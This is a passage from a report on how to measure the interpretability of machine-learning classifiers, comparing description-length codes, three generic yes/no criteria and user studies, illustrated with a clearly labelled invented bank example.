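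Another reply is to fix the code in advance, so that nobody can adjust it to favour a particular model. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019) do this for rule lists in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*. They use a standard whole-number code for the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, and they give every possible condition the same number of bits. One of their examples classifies animals with four one-condition rules and a default. The rules take 31.1 bits and the data take 110.4.

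We can try this code on the bank's trees by turning the last leaf of each into a default and leaving the error bits as they were. There are eight possible conditions ("steady income", "no steady income" and so on), so each one takes 3 bits. The small tree then takes 29.3 bits and the large one 95.8. Including the error bits, the small tree's total is 46 bits shorter. The large tree's code is so long because a rule list repeats conditions that a tree tests only once.

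Fixing the code in advance prevents cheating, but the result still depends on the code. Code B and the rule-list code were both in print long before anyone invented this bank, and they give conflicting results. There are also other codes to choose from. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) lists four papers from 1989 to 1998 that apply MDL to decision trees.

Grünwald's own answer to the arbitrary choice of code is "refined" MDL, which scores a whole family of models at once instead of writing down any single member. It uses a universal code. As *Minimum Description Length Principle* explains, "universal" here means nearly as short as possible for a given family of models and does not refer to general-purpose languages. The complexity of a family depends on how many different patterns its members could fit. This method removes the arbitrary choice only for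 a limited number of well-behaved families.

Unfortunately, it also removes what an interpretability test is supposed to measure. A loan officer reads one particular tree, not the family of all trees with seven nodes. Grünwald and Roos note that in the standard version, a family with only one member has a complexity of zero. The bank's two finished trees would therefore score the same. Proença and van Leeuwen say that selecting one particular rule list calls for a two-part code. *Seqret* (2025), which looks for rules in sequences of events, uses one because it aims to obtain the rules themselves.

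### Bits for different types of model

Every model can be written in bits, so description length can be computed for both a tree and an SVM, whereas a node count applies only to the tree. Bibal and Frénay, citing Lavesson and Davidsson, argue that description length still cannot compare different types of model, because the result depends on how the model's parameters are encoded.

The effect can be large, as with the bank's SVM. Encoding its 48 errors takes 211.7 bits. If we write each of its 130 weights with 8 bits, the weights take another 1,040 bits, and the total of about 1,252 is more than three times the number of bits needed if we always guess "will repay". If 4 bits per weight are enough to preserve its forecasts, the weights take 520 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where the chosen precision of the parameters affects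 the balance between size and fit.

However, there are only 16 possible applicants, so the sender could list the SVM's 16 forecasts in an agreed order. This takes 16 bits, one fewer than the small tree takes under code A. The SVM's total falls to 227.7 bits, well below that of either tree, so the choice of code determines whether the SVM ranks as the bank's best model or as much worse than a blind guess.

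Storing the SVM's output as a fifth feature called "score" also shortens the description. Under code A with five features, a tree that only tests whether the score is positive takes 7.3 bits, because the receiver already has every feature in the table. A careful tester would add the bits needed to define the score, but that means encoding the SVM again.

### Short for a machine, clear to a person

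Even if everyone accepted the same code, a short description need not be easy to understand. The 17-bit string above describes the small tree completely, but a loan officer would find it hard to read. Just one of the tree's four rules, written in English, is easier to read but takes 600 bits (75 characters at 8 bits each).

Defenders of MDL can fairly answer that nobody has to read the string. Proença and van Leeuwen, like *Seqret*, use only the length of the code, which represents the amount of information in the model, and the officer can still look at a diagram. But nothing in the theory implies that models with less information are easier to understand. Quinlan and Rivest say that their real objective is accuracy on new cases, and they use the communication problem only to find an accurate tree.

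Complexity in refined MDL is even further from what a reader would mean by the word. Grünwald compares two formulas for how bright a light of intensity x appears, a·xᵇ and a·ln(x + b). Each has two adjustable numbers, and they look about equally easy to read. The first is much more complex in the MDL sense because it can fit more patterns. When experimenters generated small, noisy samples from the second formula, the first still fitted better in 67% of the trials.

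Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, accept that preferring short models helps prevent overfitting, but deny that it makes rules more interpretable. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people and found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules. In two of the four subject areas, people preferred longer ones. The study measured how plausible the rules seemed, which is closer to acceptability than to understanding, so it doesn't show that longer rules are easier to follow, but it is evidence against using brevity as a measure of everything people want from a rule.

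The most promising reply is to build the code from concepts that the user already has. A code length is equivalent to a probability, as *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) notes, so choosing a code for models amounts to choosing a prior distribution over them. The bank could give short codewords to the features its officers use most: 1 bit for steady income, 2 for large debts, and 3 each for a phone contract and five years in the same job. The small tree would still take 17 bits. If the bank replaced "steady income" with "phone contract", the tree would take 19 bits, although its number of nodes would stay the same. An experienced officer's code could also include a single codeword for "sound finances", for which a trainee's code would need several.

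This is an improvement because the score now depends on the reader as well as the model. But the codewords reflect how familiar the features are, not whether the officer can follow what the tree does with them. If the bank swapped the forecasts on two leaves, so that applicants with a steady income passed if they had large debts and failed if they didn't, the tree would still take 17 bits. The bank could add bits for surprising forecasts, but the score would then measure justifiability.

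The bank would also need codewords, which it could estimate from how often each feature appears in its officers' written decisions, since these would show what the officers usually consider. To find out whether the 2 extra bits for "phone contract" correspond to any extra difficulty, it would have to give officers both trees and count their mistakes.

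## Generic tests: three questions for any type of model

Node counts can't rank a tree against a support vector machine (SVM), and description lengths can do so only under a code that somebody has to choose. Backhaus and Seiffert (2014), in *Classification in high-dimensional spectral data*, avoid counting. They ask three yes-or-no questions about a type of model and give it a point for each "yes":

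- The feature question: can the model select features, so that it ignores inputs it doesn't need?
- The typical-case question: can it provide class-typical data points, meaning examples that represent a whole class?
- The boundary question: do its parameters directly encode information about the decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another?

The grade runs from 0 to 3. The test works for any classifier because none of its questions refers to nodes, rules or support vectors. Lisboa and colleagues have a longer table of properties, and generic benchmarks exist for neural networks, but these three questions are the simplest example of a generic test.

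The questions make more sense given that Backhaus and Seiffert work at a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, Germany, on classifying materials by the light they reflect or scatter. A year earlier, in *Quantitative Measurements of model interpretability for the analysis of spectral data* (2013), they had said that interpretability was so far "more or less subjective" and described it as a model's capability to deliver information about the data it was built on. This differs from how well a person understands the model. For example, an engineer who learns from a model that 20 of 256 wavelengths are enough can buy a cheaper sensor, even if nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

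### Coffee, whisky and crispbread

The 2014 study compares prototype-based, kernel-based and support-vector methods on three real datasets. It assesses accuracy, interpretability and model size separately, so high accuracy can't offset poor interpretability. An earlier version, in *Workshop New Challenges in Neural Computation 2012* (edited by Hammer and Villmann), gives the data and results in detail.

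For the coffee data, a hyperspectral camera measured the light that green coffee beans reflect at 256 wavelengths. The classifier had to tell four varieties apart, with 2,000 spectra for each. The whisky data came from Raman spectroscopy, in which a laser shines on a sample and shifts in the energy of the scattered light reveal the sample's chemical bonds. The data covered six distilleries, with 400 spectra for each. In the crispbread data, the classifier had to distinguish sunflower seeds, dough and background, with 616 spectra for each.

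One of the three methods, generalized relevance learning vector quantization (GRLVQ), is a prototype model. It measures the distance from a spectrum v to a prototype w as

d(v, w) = λ₁(v₁ − w₁)² + λ₂(v₂ − w₂)² + …

with one term for each wavelength. Each λ is a weight, learned in training, for how relevant that wavelength is. A radial basis function network with relevance learning (rRBF) uses the same distance, but its prototypes don't simply compete to be nearest. Each responds more strongly the closer the spectrum is, and a second layer adds up the responses into a score for every class. The third method was a linear SVM.

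| Dataset | GRLVQ | rRBF | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green coffee | 90.2% (32) | 96.7% (32) | 96.9% (3,159) |
| Whisky | 93.9% (48) | 96.3% (48) | 84.1% (1,590) |
| Crispbread | 98.8% (30) | 99.0% (30) | 98.4% (176) |

The percentages are each method's best accuracy on test data, and the numbers in brackets are the number of prototypes, or the average number of support vectors, in the model that achieved it. The SVM was slightly the most accurate method on coffee and by far the least accurate on whisky. It was also very large. Each run trained on four-fifths of the data, so the coffee SVM kept about half of its training spectra as support vectors, and the whisky SVM kept more than four-fifths.

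The size figures are a little unfair to the SVM because a linear kernel needs only one weight per wavelength to separate two classes. libSVM, the software in this study, separates classes in pairs, and four coffee varieties make six pairs. Six lists of 256 weights, plus six constants, could therefore replace the 3,159 stored spectra without changing any answer. Like the rule counts, the size measure depends on how somebody writes the model down.

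The workshop version compares what the methods reveal but doesn't grade them. GRLVQ put most of its weight on a few wavelengths, which is useful to know when choosing a sensor. The rRBF's weights were flat or unspecific, and the SVM offered no such profile. According to Bibal and Frénay, the 2014 article grades SVMs 1 out of 3, below other models that get 2 or 3. Later users of the criteria give GRLVQ at least 2, for its learned weights and its prototypes. The rRBF is harder to grade because its prototypes adapt to all the training data rather than to one class, so they may not be typical of any class.

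### Why an SVM gets one point

The bank's hypothetical SVM fails the feature question because its kernel compares an applicant with each support vector on all four features, and no parameter can exclude a feature from the comparison.

The SVM does poorly on the typical-case question. It stores 130 real borrowers as support vectors, but they would be poor examples for a trainee learning what a good borrower looks like. Support vectors come from the border of a class, where cases are hardest to tell apart. In the usual kind of SVM, every training case that the model gets wrong becomes a support vector, so the 130 include all 48 borrowers whom the bank's SVM misclassifies.

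The SVM scores its only point on the boundary question because of its "stored support vectors and kernel", a phrase Bibal and Frénay quote. Together with the weights and the constant, these give the boundary's equation, f(x) = 0. *Towards the Linear Algebra Based Taxonomy of XAI Explanations* (2023) also notes that SVMs may provide an explicit equation for the boundary.

### Grading the prototype model

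The bank's prototype model measures distance the same way as GRLVQ. Its invented weights are 0.6 for a steady income, 0.3 for large debts, 0.1 for five years in the same job and 0 for a phone contract. With the features in the same order, and 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the "approve" prototype is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the "refuse" prototype is (0, 1, 0, 1).

Suppose an applicant has a steady income, large debts, less than five years in the job and a phone contract, which is (1, 1, 0, 1). The weighted squared distances are

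to "approve": 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.4

to "refuse": 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.6

The "approve" prototype is nearer, so the model forecasts repayment. We can also say how clear the case is. GRLVQ's training algorithm adjusts the prototypes and weights to lower the total, over all training cases, of

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If this applicant repaid, the value is (0.4 − 0.6) / (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.2. The best possible value is −1, for someone who matches the correct prototype on every feature that counts. Mohammadi, Mutatiina and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of extragalactic Ultra-Compact Dwarfs and Globular Clusters using Explainable AI techniques*, treat this figure as a measure of confidence. By that standard, the bank's model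 is not at all sure about this applicant.

The model earns the feature point, because the zero weight drops the phone contract. It earns the typical-case point too, because each prototype is a complete description of a typical borrower. For the boundary question, we need the applicants for whom the two distances are equal:

0.6(1 − x₁) + 0.3x₂ + 0.1(1 − x₃) = 0.6x₁ + 0.3(1 − x₂) + 0.1x₃

which simplifies to

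1.2x₁ + 0.2x₃ = 0.4 + 0.6x₂

The model approves when the left side is larger. Anyone who has the prototypes and weights can derive this equation, but the model doesn't store it. The grade is therefore 2 if "directly encoded" means that the model must store the boundary explicitly, and 3 if the parameters only need to determine it.

Both readings cause problems. Under the generous one, every classifier with fixed parameters gets the point, even a neural network with billions of them, because the parameters always determine where the answer changes. The strict one is hard to state so that the SVM gets the point and the prototype model does not. The SVM's boundary is where a sum of 130 terms and a constant equals zero, and the prototype model's is where two short sums are equal, so it seems odd to give the point only to the SVM.

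A tree can leave features out, as the small tree leaves out the phone contract. It provides no typical cases. The leaf for "steady income and no large debts", for example, covers four of the 16 possible applicants without marking any of them as typical. The tree's questions show exactly where the forecast changes. These grades for the bank's models are this report's, not Backhaus and Seiffert's.

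| Model (invented) | Selects features? | Typical cases? | Boundary directly encoded? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Large tree | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| SVM | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Prototype model | yes | yes | depends on the reading | 2 or 3 |

The prototype model does as well as the trees or better, but its boundary equation shows that income alone decides every case. For anyone with a steady income, the left side is at least 1.2 and the right side at most 1. For anyone without one, the left side is at most 0.2 and the right side at least 0.4. The weights on debts and job affect the model's confidence but never its answer. A rule based only on income would therefore make the same 60 errors, four fewer than the small tree, and a real bank would take that as a reason to retrain the tree. A loan officer who saw a weight of 0.3 on large debts would reasonably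 assume that debts could lead to a rejection. So even a careful reader could misunderstand the model, although it has two or three of the desired properties.

### The criteria as a design goal

Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020), in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*, use the three criteria to decide what to build. They repeat the SVM's grade of 1, then argue for prototype models with learned feature weights. The prototypes answer the typical-case question and the weights answer the feature question. Further extensions let the user plot the boundary. They claim, with suitable caution, that their classifiers satisfy "at least 2 of the 3" criteria. Mohammadi and colleagues, who use related models to find star clusters and compact dwarf galaxies, read the criteria more generously and claim all three because the boundaries "can be extracted and visualised".

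Ghosh and colleagues' models compare the directions of data points instead of the distances between them, so the models can skip missing values. On records of 303 people, 139 of whom had heart disease, their best two-class model had a test error of 16.9%, compared with 17.0% for the best random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The prototype model could also show the basis for its predictions. It gave high weights to the type of chest pain and the number of major vessels visible in a scan, and its typical healthy person reached a higher maximum heart rate than its typical patient. A cardiologist can check claims like these. The forest also ranked the features but did not provide a typical patient.

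In the same experiment, an ordinary distance-based prototype model had an error of 45.9% because it classified everyone as healthy. It would earn the same two points as the good model, since it had a prototype for each class and learned feature weights. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that missing values may have caused the failure. They also warn that when one class is much rarer than the other, training can push the rarer class's prototype far away from the data. A tester who asks only whether this type of model can provide typical cases will still answer "yes", even though such a prototype isn't typical of anyone in the data.

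All the models did badly at sorting people into five classes, healthy and four degrees of heart disease. The prototype models were wrong about 48% to 55% of the time, while calling everyone healthy would have been wrong only 46% of the time. They had been trained on data adjusted to contain equal numbers from each class, which sacrifices some overall accuracy to find rare conditions. The prototypes still helped show why the task was hard, since several of the disease prototypes had similar values for the features that separated healthy people from patients. This supports Backhaus and Seiffert's idea that people can learn something about the data from a model's parts, even when the model predicts poorly.

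### Ability and use

The bank's two trees get the same grade, as any two models of the same type must. On the coffee data, GRLVQ got the same grade with 4 prototypes as with 32.

The grade also gives a model credit for an ability regardless of how well the model uses it. GRLVQ and the rRBF can both learn to ignore wavelengths, but only GRLVQ did so to any useful extent. The bank's SVM gets its point for the boundary with 130 support vectors, and would get it with 13 or 13,000. In the coffee study, the support vectors encoded the boundary directly, but they amounted to about 800,000 numbers, and no one could see from them where the boundary ran.

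One way to improve the test is to check the finished model, counting how many features it ignores and measuring how close each prototype is to real members of its class. The results would be much more informative, and they would reveal the prototype that classified no patients. But people would have to agree on units and thresholds for these measurements, so the test would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

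Sometimes a model type is too broad a category. Some prototype models use a kernel, as SVMs do, and each of their prototypes is a weighted combination in a space that the kernel defines only implicitly, so nobody can look at it directly. Hofmann, Schleif and colleagues (2014), in *Learning interpretable kernelized prototype-based models*, try to recover readable prototypes by approximating each one with a sparse counterpart. A tester would therefore have to decide whether "prototype model" covers the kernel version and whether an approximation counts as a typical case.

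### Adding up the points

Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, but there are only four grades. Three patterns share grade 1 and another three share grade 2. On the strict reading of the boundary question, the bank's trees and its prototype model both get a 2. The trees fall short of 3 because they have no typical cases, and the prototype model falls short because its boundary isn't stated.

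Adding the points treats the properties as equally valuable, which nothing in the questions justifies. A clerk who has to tell a refused applicant what would have changed the decision needs the boundary, while a trainee who wants to know what a good borrower looks like needs the prototypes. Feature selection saves money when each wavelength adds to the cost of a camera, but the bank has only four features and already collects them all. It is better to report the three answers separately, in a three-column table that takes up little more room than a single grade.

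The total is also easy to inflate with the same trick used to game the node count. A tree that only tests the SVM's stored score gets 2 points and the SVM itself gets 1, although both give every applicant the same answer for the same reasons.

### Points from outside the model

Many tools now produce explanations for models that don't come with any. To measure feature importance in a random forest, Mohammadi and colleagues shuffle the values of one feature and check how much the accuracy of the trees falls. If it doesn't fall, the forest's accuracy doesn't depend on that feature. They add that the results could be used for feature selection. But the same method works on an SVM, so if it counts towards the interpretability of a random forest, it should count towards that of an SVM too.

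The boundary question has the same problem. In *How to visualize a classifier?*, from the same 2012 workshop, Schulz, Gisbrecht and colleagues propose a general way to draw a classifier's boundary. They project the training cases onto a plane, sample points across the plane, map each point back into the original space, and classify it there. The contours between the predicted classes map the boundary near the training data. The classifier only has to supply a class and some measure of each point's distance from the boundary, so the method works as readily for an SVM as for a prototype model.

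Typical cases are just as easy to add. The bank could average the borrowers the SVM approves and call the result a prototype. With enough tools, every model gets 3 out of 3, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

The obvious remedy is to count only what the model contains. Ghosh and colleagues do roughly this when they set aside general-purpose tools and concentrate on models that are interpretable by design. This is tidier, and it also avoids relying on explanations from outside the model, which can be wrong about it. A tree's questions are part of the model, so they can't be wrong in the same way. *SIC* (2025), which builds interpretable image classifiers, notes that the usual methods for estimating each input's contribution can be accurate when there are few inputs but introduce approximation errors for large inputs such as images.

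Even so, the model and the tool are hard to separate. Some of the prototype models with the highest claimed grades give each class its own set of weights, which makes the decision boundary curved. Ghosh and colleagues say that drawing the boundary then takes extra effort. If a prototype model earns its third point for that drawing, it is hard to see why the workshop's map of an SVM should earn nothing. Testers can at least say which points come from the model alone and which require a tool, and name the tool.

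A tester can score a model on all three questions without consulting any users. The questions are reasonable guesses, made with spectral data in mind, about what helps people understand a classifier. Finding out whether typical cases do help, or whether people prefer two prototypes to a tree with seven nodes, would require studying users. Someone who sorts coffee by machine and someone who has to justify a refused loan might well want different questions.

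## Specific tests: measuring what users can do with a model

Before recruiting anyone for a specific test, the tester has to decide who the users are, what they need the model for, in what form they will see it, what to measure, and how many people to recruit. The tester should also choose the method of analysis in advance, because someone who chooses it after seeing the answers can pick whichever method favours the model they prefer.

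### Users and task

Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, draw on human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software. They recommend starting with the research question. If the bank only wants to know what confuses its officers about decision trees, it can watch five of them work with one and take notes. Bibal and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Nielsen and Landauer that five users can reveal 85% of usability problems. This is consistent with each problem affecting about 31% of users, since the chance that at least one of five users runs into it is then 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84. But if a problem affects only one user in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will run into it.

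To choose between two trees, the bank needs to test them on enough people for a statistical analysis, and those people should resemble its loan officers. Researchers often recruit students instead. Bibal and colleagues defend this in some cases because students who have taken the same courses know roughly the same things, so differences in their scores are more likely to come from the models. This is a good reason to use students to rank two trees, but it doesn't show that loan officers would get the same scores.

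Some testers screen their participants. *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, a 2017 paper on a rule-learning method, describes a quiz for 70 undergraduates in a machine-learning class, who earned credit as an incentive to answer accurately. They first answered a question about what rules are, and the 66 who passed went on to the models. Screening removes answers from people who never understood the task, but the results then apply only to people who already know how to read a rule. If the bank's officers have never seen a rule list, the bank should train them first or include everyone in the test.

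The subject matter also affects the results. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, designed a survey around a dataset of animals, with 17 mostly yes-or-no attributes (does it have feathers, does it breathe) and seven classes. They chose animals because everyone knows the basic facts and nobody has much of an advantage. But this also means people can answer from general knowledge, such as that an animal with feathers is a bird, without looking at the tree.

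*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) tried to prevent this by telling participants that the answers depended only on the model's structure and that they should ignore any conflict with reality. It is safer to include cases where the model and common sense disagree. For example, the bank's small tree approves an applicant with no steady income, large debts and five years in the same job, because that branch has no test for debts. An officer who predicts this approval has probably read the tree. The bank could also have a control group guess the forecasts without seeing any model. If they got 70% right, a score of 80% with the model would look much less impressive.

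### The form of the model

Whether participants see a diagram, a table or a page of text can decide the result.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared four formats: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary "if … then …" rules and oblique rules. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, with the answer for each. An oblique rule tests a weighted sum of several features instead of one feature at a time. Inexperienced users solved problems with the models while the experimenters recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence in their answers. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures. In a vote after the test, users clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

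This result is useful because trees are the usual example of a readable model, but it does not mean that tables are better in general. A table suits a reader who wants to look up one case, and it stays short only when there are few combinations to list.

The bank's SVM shows how much the format can matter. The officers will get nearly every forecast right if they receive its 16-row table, but they will hardly be able to use a list of its 130 support vectors with their weights and a formula. The tester therefore has to decide which format to test. If the bank would give its officers the table, it should test the table, but the result would not apply to SVMs with forty features, which can't be given to users in that form.

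Layout may matter even when the content stays the same. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) set out to compare ways of displaying rule sets, including layouts that line up conditions on the same feature. The study's hypothesis was that the unaligned version would take substantially more time. A tester who compares two models should therefore draw them in the same style, with the same fonts and colours, unless the test is about style.

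### What to measure

Piltaver and colleagues list six tasks. People can do four of them correctly or incorrectly:

- *Classify* is forward prediction.
- *Explain* asks what would have to change for the model to answer differently. The small tree refuses someone with no steady income and less than five years in the job, and five years in the job would be enough to reverse that.
- *Validate* asks whether a general statement is true of the model. "The tree refuses everyone with large debts" is false, because of the applicant with five years in the same job.
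- *Discover* asks for a property that is unusual within a class, such as approved applicants who have no steady income.

In the other two tasks, *rate* and *compare*, people give their opinions. For *rate*, they score a tree on a five-point scale from very easy to very difficult to comprehend. For *compare*, they see two trees side by side and say which is more comprehensible.

Forward prediction questions have right answers, a computer can mark them, and the task makes sense for any model that people can look at. But people can follow one path through a tree mechanically without understanding the overall policy. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues found evidence that answering logical questions, such as those on validating a model, is considerably harder than classifying a new case. A clerk who handles one applicant at a time may need only to classify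 cases, but the *validate* questions are a better test for an auditor.

Response time can reveal differences when nearly everyone answers correctly. It can also stand in for accuracy when there is no clear right answer, as Bibal and colleagues point out for models that sort data into groups without any labels. But people can save time by guessing, so the tester should report time and accuracy together. It also matters when timing starts. In the *Multi-Value Rule Sets* quiz, the response time covered both understanding the model and using it for two predictions. Users took less than half as long with the new method as with two older ones. That difference probably reflects mostly the first reading, whereas an officer who will use the same tree every day should care more about how long the hundredth prediction takes.

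A confidence rating adds only a few seconds per question. It is most useful alongside the answer, since an officer who is wrong is more dangerous when certain than when hesitant. On its own, the rating may only measure familiarity. A hypothesis in the 2021 study of rule layouts was that participants would be most confident with the layout they already knew.

Users' opinions are the easiest thing to collect. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) surveyed students about models from six tree-learning and rule-learning algorithms, which make 15 possible pairs. Bibal and colleagues classify this as a *compare* task. Allahyari and Lavesson turned the judgments into a ranking with the analytic hierarchy process, which treats each judgment as a ratio. If someone finds a small tree three times as understandable as a large one, and the large one twice as understandable as an SVM, then the small tree should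 be six times as understandable as the SVM. People are rarely so consistent, so the method computes the scores that best fit all their answers.

The students found decision trees more understandable than rules. A survey like this can compare models of any type, and it doesn't need questions with right answers. But it measures only how understandable a model seems. Piltaver and colleagues think that some simple trees in this survey probably seemed less comprehensible because they disagreed with what the users knew. If so, the users were judging the content of the trees, much like the people whose plausibility judgments Fürnkranz and colleagues collected. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, the users' vote agreed with their performance, but the vote alone could not have shown this.

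Question order also matters, because people answer faster after the first few questions and worse when they get tired. Piltaver and colleagues handled this with a Latin square, a set of orderings in which each question appears exactly once in each position, and started each task with a practice question about a different subject. They put the opinion questions near the end, so that people could base their opinions on having used the trees. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* randomised whether the tree or the rule-based model came first, and asked participants to answer "Skip" if they couldn't work out an answer in about two minutes. The tester should decide in advance how to count skipped questions, because leaving them out of the average benefits the hardest model most.

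### Sample size and analysis

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a small pilot to decide how many people they needed for an experiment on apartment prices. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of at least $50,000 in how far people strayed from a model's predictions. The tester has to choose such a threshold because any two models will differ a little, and a large enough sample will reveal even a small difference.

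Suppose the bank recruits 160 loan officers and randomly divides them into four groups of 40, one for each model. Each officer sees their group's model on paper (the SVM is shown as a list of support vectors and a formula) and makes forward predictions for the same ten applicants. The tester chose the applicants so that each model approves five of them, so an officer who always gives the same answer scores 50%. The numbers are invented.

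| Model (invented results) | Correct forward predictions |
|---|---|
| Small tree | 92% |
| Prototype model | 84% |
| Large tree | 80% |
| SVM | 55% |

Each group gives 400 answers, but these are not 400 independent pieces of evidence. Some officers are better at this than others, so two answers from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of answers by

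1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

and 400 answers carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The standard error of the difference between two groups, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is then

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/210 + p₂(1 − p₂)/210 )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers.

| Comparison (invented) | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree and large tree | 12 points | 3.3 points | 3.6 |
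| Small tree and prototype model | 8 points | 3.1 points | 2.5 |
| Prototype model and large tree | 4 points | 3.7 points | 1.1 |
| Large tree and SVM | 25 points | 4.4 points | 5.7 |

By convention, a difference of about two standard errors counts as significant. The small tree is clearly easier to predict than the large one, and both are easier than the SVM. Officers assigned the SVM predicted its output correctly 55% of the time, which is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so they may have been guessing.

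The 4-point difference between the prototype model and the large tree is inconclusive. The data are compatible with anything from an 11-point lead for the prototype model to a 3-point lead for the tree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the bank would need about 275 officers in each group. Asking the same 40 officers more questions would not be enough. Because answers from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, however many answers 40 officers give, they provide no more information than 40/0.1 = 400 independent answers, and this comparison needs over 1,400.

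The 8-point difference between the small tree and the prototype model is harder to judge. Four models allow six comparisons, and the more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. A common correction raises the threshold for six comparisons to about 2.6 standard errors, and the difference falls just short of that. If the bank had said beforehand that it cared about this comparison, the ordinary threshold would apply. Researchers can prove they chose a comparison in advance by publishing their hypotheses before collecting data, which is called pre-registration.

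The correction for officers does not cover differences between applicants. If one applicant's case is so hard that all 40 officers misread the large tree, the tree's score drops by 10 points. Two such applicants could account for every mistake in that group. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) found differences of this kind between questions in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They gave 796 online workers ten questions each about models that predict rental prices, and analysed the answers with a statistical model that gives each person an ability and each question an easiness. The questions varied much more clearly than the people did. The bank can avoid the problem by asking about all 16 possible applicants. For larger models, the tester should sample many cases and include their difficulty in the analysis.

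The bank could also show every officer all four models. Differences in ability between officers would then cancel out, so the bank would need fewer of them. But officers who have just worked through the large tree may find the small one easier than they otherwise would, so the bank has to vary the order of the models from person to person.

### Understanding a model and correcting it

The bank presumably wants its officers to understand the model so that they make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether understanding a model leads to better decisions, in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Their study is probably the most careful of those described here.

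Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, four groups with the help of a linear model and a fifth without one. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half the participants with each model saw its weights (the "clear" version) and half saw only its predictions (the "black box"). All participants saw the same apartments with all eight of their features, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

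In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw the model's actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had one bedroom but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The experimenters had made up the one with three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both apartments far too high.

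As expected, people who saw the clear model with two features were the best at forward prediction. But they followed the model's advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model. They did say they were more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at forward prediction, so showing them how the model worked seems to have made it harder to predict.

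More surprisingly, for the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The experimenters' explanation shows how understanding a model better can lead to a worse decision. People with a black box apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price than it gave. They were wrong about the model, but they then had a sensible figure in mind when they made their own estimate. People who knew that the model added $350,000 per bathroom could predict its high price, and may have stayed close to it. The list of weights may also have distracted them from the apartment itself.

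Two further experiments support this, though not completely. In the third, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they met the model. This let the experimenters calculate the weight of advice,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

which is 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards the model. It did not differ significantly between the simplest clear model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistakes. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the forward predictions and showed half the participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, clear models again led to worse corrections. With it, there was no significant difference, although for the oddest apartment the results still leaned the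 same way.

Forward prediction and error correction can therefore give opposite results for the same model, and asking for one may affect the other. The bank should measure them with different officers, or at least ask for forward predictions last. It also shouldn't conclude that clear models are bad. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weights to choose odd apartments on which the model would fail. The participants had the same weights but not the same time or training, and nobody had asked them to look for faults.

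Dinu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge which of two models would be more accurate in practice. Participants saw the explanations side by side, as bar charts of how much each feature contributed to a predicted price. One group saw bars of random length as a placebo. This group chose correctly 54.8% of the time, and 60.2% of the time on the version of the data with more features. Perhaps they picked the model with the lower displayed error, although they were told not to. The best real method, SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, reached 69.5% on the same data. That is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 above the placebo. A simple linear model, whose explanation was its own weights, did worse than the placebo on that data, at 46.7%.

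They also found no evidence that the number of features made a difference, and they question whether forward prediction is a good proxy for interpretability. That goes a bit far, because their participants had to judge accuracy, and people can understand exactly what a model does without knowing how often it is right. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an officer who does well on one task will do well on another.

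### Trust in a model nobody has seen

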